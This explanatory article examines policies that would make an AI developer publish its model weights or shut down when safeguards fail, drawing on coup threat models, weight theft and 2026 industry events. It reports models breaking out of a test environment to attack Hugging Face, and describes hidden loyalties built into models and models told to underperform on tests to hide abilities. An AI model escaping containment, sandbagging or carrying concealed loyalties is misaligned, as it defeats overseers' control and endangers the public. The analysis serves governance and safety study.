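# Conditional release policies: publishing AI models or stopping organisations when safeguards fail

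## Model weights, safeguards and the two irreversible responses

A conditional release policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties the publication of an AI model to a stated condition. Most such rules let a developer publish a model only after tests have gone well. Some people have instead proposed a rule that takes effect if the developer's safeguards fail. The developer must then publish the model so that nobody holds it alone, shut itself down, or do both, and neither step can be reversed. The proposal rests on the fact that a finished AI model is a file, so controlling the model means controlling its copies.

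### Access through a service and access by download

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the model on vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights, picks a likely next word, and repeats. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. They take enormous resources to produce but very few to copy. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, and can also change how it behaves by training it further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning.

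Most users never handle the weights file. In deployment, they type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers send back the answer. Publication means putting the weights where anyone may download them, which makes the model "open-weight". An open-weight model may not be fully open source, because developers often keep the training data and code private. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also counts a model as open once its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer withholds.

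Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sets out a spectrum of release options, from systems only the company's own staff can use, through various kinds of hosted access, to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement from a company that publishes models and also sells a fine-tuning service, describes one intermediate arrangement. Customers train the model on their own data, but the provider keeps the weights, monitors how people use them and can revoke access. Zhang puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, after which the developer can no longer update its filters, cut off a user or turn the whole system off.

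Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open release has no "undo" function, and that a corrected version helps little because people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to keep the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists irreversibility among the defining features of open-weight release. This matters for any release policy because a decision to withhold a model, unlike a decision to release it, can be reversed later.

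Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which concentrates the direct risk after publication among well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can remove the protections and upload the altered version, which less skilled users can then run.

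### Which safeguards depend on keeping the weights

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse. On a hosted service, several work in sequence. The developer may check who the customer is. A filter screens the request before it reaches the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. A second filter can check the answer, and staff or software look through usage for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible. Security measures also protect the weights from theft.

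The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a safeguard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used when it launched Fable 5 in 2026. Requests that touched on risky topics were answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This safeguard runs entirely in Anthropic's service, so someone with a copy of Fable 5's weights would have no reason to redirect requests to another model.

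Tse and colleagues reviewed an existing risk framework, written for developer-controlled models, to find the measures that would fail if a model's weights were published. Customer identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people use the model all fail because they require the developer to control access to the model. The developer also can't roll back a bad release. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but anyone can switch it off. Safeguards trained into the model remain in the published weights, but a little fine-tuning can often remove its refusals. Licence terms still apply after publication, but they offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence expressly forbade.

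Safeguards can also fail on a hosted model. Tse and colleagues observe that customers have used fine-tuning services to override refusals even while the developer kept the weights. The advantage of hosting is that the developer can notice the problem and respond.

### Four ways in which safeguards fail

Outsiders may get around a model's safeguards without taking its weights. They might word a prompt so that it gets past the refusals and filters, which researchers call a jailbreak, or use accounts in false names. In June 2026, a concern of this kind led the US Commerce Department to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes as the company's newest models. Anthropic turned both off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos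 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports Anthropic's explanation that the order concerned a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

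Theft of the weights is a worse failure, because the developer's filters and account bans cannot affect the thief's copy. It has the same effect as publishing the model to a single recipient, and the developer may not know that it has happened. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) therefore treats storage as seriously as deployment. In its example, a developer whose model could help a terrorist build a weapon of mass destruction should not even store the model until the developer can make theft by terrorists highly unlikely. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's readiness for AI threats, warns that stolen or leaked weights could lead to a destructive race between the United States and a foreign power.

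The same paper describes a hypothetical failure caused by insiders rather than an intruder. A company builds a system that could undermine the authority of the US government, perhaps by creating new weapons or by being extraordinarily persuasive. The system does what its makers ask, and the company's leaders decide to seek power for themselves. The usual protections leave a gap here because the people who run the filters and read the logs are the ones misusing the model.

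Finally, a government may take control of how a model is used. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Lawfare reported that he wanted Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic was refusing to let it be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. People disagree about whether such a takeover would be a failure. Someone who thinks elected governments should decide how AI is used may see it as a safeguard, and the Lawfare article argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, not the Pentagon or the company.

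Jailbreakers and thieves are outsiders, while company leaders and governments are, or have become, the people in control. Some events involve both groups. In the June 2026 case, the stated worry was about outsiders, but the episode also showed how much power a government has over a model that runs on one company's computers.

### What a developer can do after a failure

A developer can patch the weakness, withdraw the product while keeping the weights (as Anthropic did in June), or pause the training and release of further models. It can reverse any of these decisions later, but publishing the weights is permanent for the reasons already given.

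Dissolution, which means ending the developer as a legal and working body, is permanent in a looser sense. The company is gone, but its staff can found or join another. Its chips also remain, and its weights pass to a new owner unless someone erases them. One commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post from June 2026, expected that if Google closed itself, the US government would demand the weights, the chips and all the research on national security grounds.

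| Failure | Patch | Withdraw | Pause | Publish | Dissolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders defeat the protections | Closes the known gap | Cuts off attackers and ordinary customers alike | Delays stronger models; leaves the current one in service | Ends the remaining service controls; gives defenders the model too | Ends the service; weights need erasing or a new owner |
| Thieves take the weights | Protects only what they have not yet copied | Leaves the stolen copy working | Limits what a second theft could yield | Ends the thieves' exclusive hold; gives the model to everyone else | Leaves the stolen copy working |
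| The developer's leaders misuse the model | Needs someone able to overrule them | Leaves internal use untouched | Denies them stronger models, if it binds them | Ends their exclusive hold; leaves them their copy | Takes away their staff and legal body; copies may remain |
| A government takes control of its use | Needs the government's consent | May meet a legal order to continue | May meet the same order | Ends its exclusive hold, if the developer acts in time | May lead to seizure of weights and chips |

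The entries describe what each response can affect, not whether anyone should choose it. Patching and withdrawal suit a developer that means well and holds every copy of the model. They do little about a stolen copy, and when the developer's leaders are behind the misuse, both responses depend on those same leaders to act. In every row, publication leaves the model with the person misusing it and gives it to other people too, so its value depends on what those other people can do with it.

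### The rule and its partial versions

Put schematically, the combined policy reads: if trigger T occurs, publish the weights and dissolve the organisation.

No paper, law or company policy appears to state that rule in full. There are only forum discussions and a few partial versions. A commenter under *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggested that AI companies about to sell shares to the public should first secure the option of closing if things look too dangerous. This would allow a company to close without requiring it to, and it doesn't cover publishing the models. Other forum users have asked whether a company could bind itself to self-destruct if its models ever took the lead, which is unrelated to whether safeguards fail.

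The closest commitment from a major developer is an older, milder one in the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, summarises one of its pledges as a promise that, under specific conditions, OpenAI will assist another safety-conscious project that is close to completion rather than compete with it. The pledge is public and conditional, but it does not require OpenAI to publish any weights or shut down.

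Anyone adopting the combined rule would have to define T, since a single jailbreak and a confirmed theft are very different triggers. Some triggers are also hard to observe. Jailbreaks often become public, but thieves keep quiet, and leaders who misuse a model will hide the misuse, even though they are the people who must carry out the promise. Adopters would also have to specify which weights the rule covers and whether the published version keeps its refusal training. The company would have to publish before it dissolved, and once it dissolved, it would have no staff left to warn users about flaws or issue a corrected version.

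### Publishing on failure and publishing on proof of safety

Conditional policies more commonly allow release when safeguards work than when they fail. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. In July 2026, Amodei set out Anthropic's position, opposing a ban on open-weight models but calling for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

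Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, give the clearest version. They sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish a model's full weights if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously altered the model. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, for instance by offering the model through a hosted service or to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in similar stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

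Thinking Machines applied a similar policy to its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what they could do without refusals. These versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models, so the company published the models. Its standard was marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with other models and tools.

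The available evidence of safety falls short of proof. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A strict demand for proof would block every release. In practice, developers accept evidence that a model adds little risk, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate over successive releases into a large one.

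Still, a newly discovered jailbreak might oblige a developer to publish a model under one of the two policies and count against publishing it under the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects any "precommitment to release open-weight models, regardless of the risks". It is arguing against the belief that weights should always be public, but the objection would also apply to a promise to publish a dangerous model because its safeguards had failed.

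The failure rule requires a developer to publish a model if its safeguards fail, while the safety rule allows publication only after a finding that it is acceptably safe. A developer can be sure of following both rules only if safeguards never fail on a model that tests have not already cleared for publication. A modest model may well meet this condition. A model in the red zone is by definition not cleared, so if its safeguards failed, the developer would have to break one of them.

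## The case for publishing a model when its safeguards fail

A developer that publishes a red-zone model after its safeguards fail gives everyone a model that it had judged too dangerous to release. This makes sense only if leaving the weights where they are would be worse. Nobody appears to have published a full argument for that view, but writers on coups, theft and computer security have supplied most of its parts. Together they give four premises:

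1. Exclusive access to a sufficiently powerful model is dangerous, whoever has it.
2. When safeguards fail, someone gains that access: a thief, a government or the developer's own leaders.
3. Publishing the weights ends it.
4. If people know that capturing a model will lead to its publication, they have less reason to capture it.

The first three premises are reasons to publish after a failure, and the fourth is a reason to announce the policy in advance. The conclusion also depends on the model being more dangerous when one party holds it than when everyone does, which is not among the premises. Someone who rejects that claim could accept all four premises and still oppose publication.

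### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the first premise. It concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. At present even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI able to do their jobs would remove this check.

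They expect access to the best AI to narrow in two stages. First, the number of leading projects shrinks as training costs rise beyond what most companies can pay, and a government may merge the remaining projects for security. Then, once AI can do AI research, the first project to automate its research could pull far ahead of the others.

Access then narrows inside the leading project. The company restricts its most dangerous models, but its chief executive or a head of state citing national security can demand an exemption. AI systems replace the human researchers who would have used the strongest models and noticed what they could do. The few people left with access could conceal the models' abilities, for instance by telling them to do badly on tests.

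Davidson said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies of a model on the computers that trained it. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of that capacity would have the equivalent of a million capable people working out how to take power.

The report describes several ways to use such an advantage. A company's AI could design small drones and run the factories that build them, with no human workers to raise the alarm. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into the robots and drones an army already uses, disabling some and commanding the rest. Neither plan requires control of the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A head of state might not need military AI at all, because superhuman advice on campaigning,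 law and persuasion could help them win elections by large margins and then remove the checks on their power one at a time.

Exclusive access also allows a slower method. A chief executive could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next model and instruct that model to pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, the military might buy systems that secretly obey the executive. Outside auditors might miss the loyalty because their own AI would be weaker than the developer's.

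The people in charge need not start out wanting power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a forum essay, points out that a small group that had built AGI might be afraid to give up control because its members could then be tried for reckless decisions they made while building it. Ordinary security policy can also create exclusive access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order under which the government would see certain new models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold would determine which models qualify. The arrangement is nominally voluntary and the government's head start is temporary, so it falls far short of a coup.

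Some people who worry more about AI seizing power than about humans doing so object to the first premise. In the forum discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter suggested that if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and also ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely, it might be the best available outcome. A reply argued that a coup would make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to train AI to deceive auditors, deploy it without proper safeguards and carry out plans that they did not fully understand.

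### The remedies that the coup researchers propose

Forethought recommends rules against using AI to help with a coup, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of access and authority, but it does not include publishing weights among these protections. The technical measures include audits for hidden loyalties and security strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders.

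The report does accept that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. It rejects this for dangerous capabilities and recommends a different degree of sharing for each kind:

- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, which developers should not share widely.
- Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems, and to others later.
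- Employees and outside auditors should have the AI research capabilities that they need to detect hidden loyalties.
- The public should have strategic and general intellectual capabilities wherever possible.

A developer could provide all of this through a hosted service without giving anyone the weights.

Davidson was more explicit in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said the danger of coups was a reason to have two or three leading projects instead of one, since each could check the others' models for hidden loyalties. He did not think it was a reason to open-source superhuman AI. For political strategy tools, he suggested giving access to 100 employees, 100 members of each party in Congress, and people in the executive, the intelligence services and the courts. He would fully restrict help with biological weapons. The closest he came to publication was suggesting that a future multinational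 project could store copies of its weights in several countries, so that the United States could not seize them and cut the others off.

The coup analysis therefore supports ending exclusive access, but by narrower means than publication. Advocates of publication have one best argument that those means would not be enough, which is that auditors, legislators and rival projects can act as a check only if they already have access when the trouble begins. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader might remove many of the protections they propose on the way to seizing power. Publication takes one act by someone with a copy of the file, and it is permanent. Just Security, a law and policy site, treats that permanence as a danger, but it would be the main attraction for someone trying to stop a coup.

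### Whether failure creates exclusive access and publication ends it

The second premise is false for many failures. A jailbreak that circulates online gives nobody exclusive access, because anyone with an account can try it. After a theft, at least the thief and the developer both have the model. The premise is most plausible when the developer's leaders use the model for their own ends or a government takes it over. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made a government takeover less remote.

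Advocates can reply that a thief gains an unrestricted copy, while the public may have only a restricted version or none. One participant in the *AI-enabled coups* discussion was as worried about hackers as about leaders. A hacker who impersonated a trusted employee or secretly altered the training code might attempt the same kind of coup.

A different weakness of the third premise is that weights are only part of what makes a model powerful. Davidson noted that some models give much better answers when they use more computing power, so equal access to a model does not mean equal access to its abilities. A company with a million chips and a university with a hundred could run the same model and get very different results. The people who already control the model can also train a better one. If AI research has sped up as much as the coup scenarios assume, the published version could be out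 of date within months. Publication would also spread any hidden loyalty in the model, although it would let independent researchers look for one.

Advocates reply that groups can check a powerful actor without being equally powerful. Opposition parties, courts, other companies and foreign governments could use the published model to find weaknesses in their own defences and to understand what the other side can do. Davidson made a similar point when he welcomed British plans for national computing clusters, calling them an insurance policy against a seizure of power in the United States. But a developer could privately supply most of the institutions that have enough chips to run a very large model. Publishing the model would also give access to people the developer would not have chosen, including some who could help check power and some who are dangerous.

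Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. He put that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and compared the event to COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 deaths a year, so the 100,000 figure depends on a higher chance or on worse pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain.

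He nevertheless thought that the benefits of publishing such models probably outweighed the deaths. He expected publication to reduce the risk of coups and of AI escaping human control, because outside researchers could study the models and the public would learn what AI can do. He did not campaign for publication, however, and he expected it to become harmful once models were strong enough to speed up progress in AI research by about half, or to copy and sustain themselves without human help.

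This is a problem for the publication argument because the coup scenarios involve models well beyond that point. Exclusive access becomes most dangerous at about the level of ability where Greenblatt thinks publication does more harm than good. He does say he might change his mind if researchers had largely solved the problem of keeping AI under control, which the interview with Davidson assumes they have.

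### When thieves already have the weights

A separate argument, which does not depend on coups, is that once an adversary has stolen a model's weights, keeping them secret shuts out only defenders and the public. For example, a hostile intelligence service that had copied the weights could use the model to look for flaws in hospital or power-grid software, while the people who maintain that software could not use the model to find the flaws first.

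How much this matters depends on what a thief would do with the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee also thinks that a thief would learn little from the weights alone about how to build better models. If Banerjee is right, a stolen model is mainly valuable for use where nobody is watching, which is the use that publication is supposed to counter.

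The argument for publication overstates how much protection is lost when a model is stolen. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it from other states, criminals and terrorists, so secrecy still protects against everyone except the thief. Publication would end that protection and might give a terrorist group a model it could never have stolen. The developer could also give defenders access through its own service without publishing the model. Advocates of publication can answer that the thief may sell the model or lose it to another thief, and that a list of approved defenders will leave out many of the small organisations that attackers target.

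Even for the organisations that get the model, the benefit is uncertain. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the frontier lag, the time that open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, at about six months, and values it as a period in which closed models could help society prepare for dangerous open ones. A developer that published its best model would give up that period for everyone to offset one thief's lead. If the developer only suspected a theft, there might be no lead to offset.

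### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security researchers have long had to decide when to publish something dangerous. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum essay whose author endorsed only about half of it, explains the usual practice. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the people responsible for the software, gives them time to fix it, and may then publish the details, including working code. When Google broke SHA-1, a widely used method of checking that nobody had altered a file, it announced the result and waited 90 days before releasing the code. The deadline pushes companies to make repairs they might otherwise put off, and publication helps other researchers find similar flaws.

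Google's security researchers use a much shorter deadline, normally seven days, when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Active exploitation is the closest match to stolen weights. In both cases, the adversary already has the means to do harm, so waiting harms the public more than usual.

The comparison with software fails because no one can send out a fix for a model that everyone has. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its customers, after which the published exploit code is of little use against anyone who has installed it. With a published model, defenders would have to deal separately with each harmful thing it could do, and it might be able to do things that nobody had tested. A capable model can also go on finding new flaws, whereas exploit code works only on the flaw it was written for.

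The essay adapts the practice to publishing AI models. Before publication, someone would test what new harms the model could cause, tell the relevant authorities and work with them until society could withstand those harms. If the model could write convincing fraudulent emails, people would first need a free tool that reliably detected them. If it could help someone make a virus, the authorities would have to make DNA suppliers screen their orders or shut down those that refused. The developer could not set a deadline, even if the protection took a decade to build, and could never publish a model whose dangers had no remedy. The essay thus uses the analogy to support publication once defences are ready, which they seldom will be when a developer's safeguards have just failed.

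Commenters doubted that even this version would work. One expected it to amount to a ban, because nobody could show that a model had no new harmful uses and nobody would have much reason to certify that society was ready. Another worried that better ways of adapting a model could make it dangerous after its release.

The author also mentions biology, where researchers discourage open discussion of vulnerabilities, partly because biological vulnerabilities are hard to fix. The biologist Kevin Esvelt told nobody about his idea for a gene drive, a way of spreading a genetic change through a wild population, until he was sure that it would help defenders more than attackers. The software comparison therefore best fits a model whose main danger is hacking, since defenders can patch the flaws it finds. Even then, security practice suggests telling defenders first and publishing later, and a developer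 that published on the day of a theft would skip the early warning that makes disclosure safe.

### Publication as a threat

The fourth premise is that a credible promise to publish a model acts as a deterrent, because it makes capturing the model less worthwhile for a government or an executive who wants it because nobody else has it. Leakers of secret documents have tried something similar. In July 2010 WikiLeaks posted a large encrypted file named "insurance" for anyone to download. Observers took it as a threat to release the key if the authorities moved against the organisation or its founder, Julian Assange. In 2013 the journalist Glenn Greenwald said that Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, had arranged for several people to get his full archive if anything happened to him.

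Neither arrangement stopped the authorities from pursuing Assange or Snowden. British police arrested Assange in December 2010, and the United States later charged him. It charged Snowden and revoked his passport within weeks of his first disclosures. WikiLeaks does not appear to have released the key to its 2010 file. The threats may have discouraged something worse, such as a kidnapping, but there is no way to tell because governments rarely disclose the operations they decide against.

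The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out at the time that Snowden's arrangement also gave anyone who wanted the documents public a reason to kill him. A promise to publish model weights would create the same incentive to trigger a release. A country with weaker AI could stage a theft, or fake evidence of one, to get the best model in the world. Accidents can also trigger a release. In 2011 WikiLeaks lost control of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables after a book printed the password to an encrypted copy that had spread online.

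The threat will not deter everyone. A terrorist who wants to use a model once does not care how many other people have it. A chief executive planning a coup may control the publication process, and a government may seize the weights before anyone can publish them. Announcing the policy could prompt the government to seize them sooner. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release of Fable 5 only after long negotiations, and because of filters that would no longer protect the model if it were published. A government that cautious might not leave a stronger model with a company that had promised to publish it.

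Advocates can still argue that a deterrent is worth having if it works on only some people. Davidson and his co-authors think many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy chance, and the prospect of losing exclusive access to the model would make a coup look less attractive. The deterrent would require copies of the model in several places and people able to release them without the leaders' consent, which raises the problem of how a developer could bind itself.

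Leaked documents mostly hurt the government pursuing the leaker, which is the party the threat is meant to deter. Published weights could hurt anyone, so a government deciding whether to seize a model might reasonably doubt that its developer would expose millions of uninvolved people to a danger the developer itself had called unacceptable.

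## The case for stopping the organisation

A developer that stops its own work doesn't give anyone new access to its dangerous model, so it avoids the main objection to publication. But stopping can mean anything from taking a product offline for a week to closing the company. These steps differ in what they prevent and in whether the developer can later reverse them.

### Degrees of stopping

The mildest step is to withdraw a product or hold back a new one. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 and could bring it back because it still had the weights. But a developer can still use a model it keeps from customers. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using it "heavily" for coding and for generating data. Holding back a model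 guards against misuse by customers, but not by the company's own leaders.

A pause in training delays stronger models. OpenAI tried a partial pause in the summer of 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and slowed its release. Around the same time, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional company, reports that OpenAI announced steps to slow training on 18 August and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

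A developer could also end frontier work, meaning it stops building stronger models for good but keeps selling the ones it has. One commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggested that Anthropic stop at Mythos 5. A developer could instead make its current generation the last to go through pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and only refine its models after that. A company that keeps its staff and chips can reverse either decision at any time, though it may have fallen behind by then.

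Deleting the weights is permanent if the developer erases every copy, including backups, and nobody has stolen one. The knowledge of how to make the model remains, however, so a developer with the same data, code and chips could train a similar one at great expense. Winding up the company is permanent only in the loose sense already described, since the staff and chips can go elsewhere. A company can delete a model and keep trading, or close without deleting it, in which case the weights can pass to creditors.

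### The argument for closing now

*A frontier AI company should shut down* calls for the most drastic of these steps. It argues that one leading company, no matter which, should close and announce that it did so because nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe. The author worries about AI that escapes human control and kills everyone. On this view, a company need not wait for a jailbreak or a theft to close, because the safeguards that matter most do not exist yet.

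The author doubts AI companies' frequent claim that stopping would achieve nothing because someone else would build the same technology. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business out of fear of its own product, governments would have to take that fear seriously. Other companies would also see that coordination might be possible. At least three have said, in effect, that they might prefer to slow down but expect their rivals to race on.

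The author thinks a shutdown would "probably not" lead companies to slow down together or governments to regulate, but argues that closing has a better chance of success than the present strategy of racing ahead with some safety research on the side. Companies already say that competition prevents them from slowing down, and the author sees no reason why that would change later.

Closing would end the company's safety research, which the author considers a small loss because that research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The company could instead stop building models and spend all its money on safety research and international coordination. The author answers the objection that safety researchers need to study the newest models by saying that much research does not require them, and that the company could arrange access to other companies' models. Such access would help only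 if other companies kept building new models, which the author wants them to stop doing.

Investors might sue if the company closed. The author believes that closing would be legal for Anthropic, because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The author is less sure about OpenAI, but its position may be stronger than the author supposes. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. It is unclear whether closing the company would count as such an issue, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues".

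The author answers the threat of a lawsuit mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a company that thinks it may kill everyone cannot use a possible lawsuit as its excuse for continuing. This removes the excuse, but shareholders could still go to court or replace the directors before the company closed.

The post ends with a challenge to people who think a safety-minded company should close under some circumstances, but not yet. They should say what the circumstances are, how anyone would know they had arrived, and why anyone should believe the company would follow through. The Hugging Face attack shows why a company might need to choose such a trigger in advance. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required." The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed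 testing on 7 July, and the models went on to break into Hugging Face. Staff judged each incident separately and kept finding reasons to continue. A rule that halted all testing at the first sign of an escape might have prevented the attack.

### Objections to closing

Several commenters thought the public would misread a shutdown and might see it as an excuse from a company that could not win the race. One wrote that Anthropic's quarrel with the White House made this worse, because closing could now look like giving in. Another thought this problem would fade if the company waited a couple of months for the news to move on. A more general objection was that hundreds of experts had already signed warnings about extinction without much effect on public debate, and that the press would say the people who closed the company had lost their senses and ruined their investors. Two commenters expected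 a shutdown to matter only if it came alongside other visible signs of danger.

The participants found no decisive precedent, and could not name a tobacco company that had closed once everyone knew that smoking was harmful. The nearest case they found was Patagonia, a clothing company that kept selling clothes after its owners gave all of its non-voting stock, 98% of the shares, to a nonprofit in 2022 to fund work on climate change.

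Other objections concerned whether a company could close at all. Shareholders who had invested for growth would be unlikely to agree, and Anthropic has since gone public, as Mills (2026) notes in the Axios article *Scoop*. Employees might take over the company or join a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do during its 2023 board crisis. The government might take the weights and chips. One participant put the chance of this at about even, but doubted that officials could assemble an organisation as good at AI development as the existing companies. On this view, most of the benefit of closing would come from skilled researchers refusing to build stronger models anywhere, so closing would achieve much less if they moved to a rival.

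The strongest objection to dissolution is that milder steps might achieve nearly as much. A company that stopped training stronger models could keep serving its customers and paying for safety research, and commenters thought it could present the decision as a choice to make its existing models more reliable. This would send a weaker signal than dissolution, because the company would give up less. But when the danger comes from outsiders, withdrawing the model and pausing training remove the same access as dissolution does. Dissolution adds most when nobody can trust the company's leaders to keep to a pause, but those leaders are also the least likely to dissolve it voluntarily.

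### The debate among staff in autumn 2026

The post described the chance that any company would close as minimal. By the autumn, some employees were publicly arguing about whether their work was too dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct.

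In November, Mills drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a wider debate at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models internal and offer the public only products built with them.

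Keeping the models internal would reduce misuse by customers, but it would create the exclusive access that worries the coup researchers. It also wouldn't contain models that escape during testing, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

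The sources were anonymous, and the article does not report how many people held each view. But it shows that stopping frontier work had become a serious topic inside the two companies. Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which is a reason to want a commitment that does not depend on executives' decisions at the time.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

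OpenAI made a limited commitment of this sort in its 2018 Charter. It pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

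The commitment depends on a rival's progress, so a failure of OpenAI's own safeguards would not trigger it. It also would not apply while OpenAI was in the lead. If a competitor pulled ahead, OpenAI would have to judge whether that competitor shared the right values and took enough care over safety, and would have a strong commercial interest in deciding that the competitor did not. The charter names nobody else to make the judgement. It does not define assistance, which could range from sharing safety research to handing over staff and chips. The two-year figure is only an example of what the parties might agree.

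It is unclear whether the promise still stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the new company would use the charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). The California Attorney General's agreement describes the charter as the principles the company will use and requires the company to publish it, but does not forbid OpenAI to change the text. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's legal mission, but this requirement does not cover changes to the charter.

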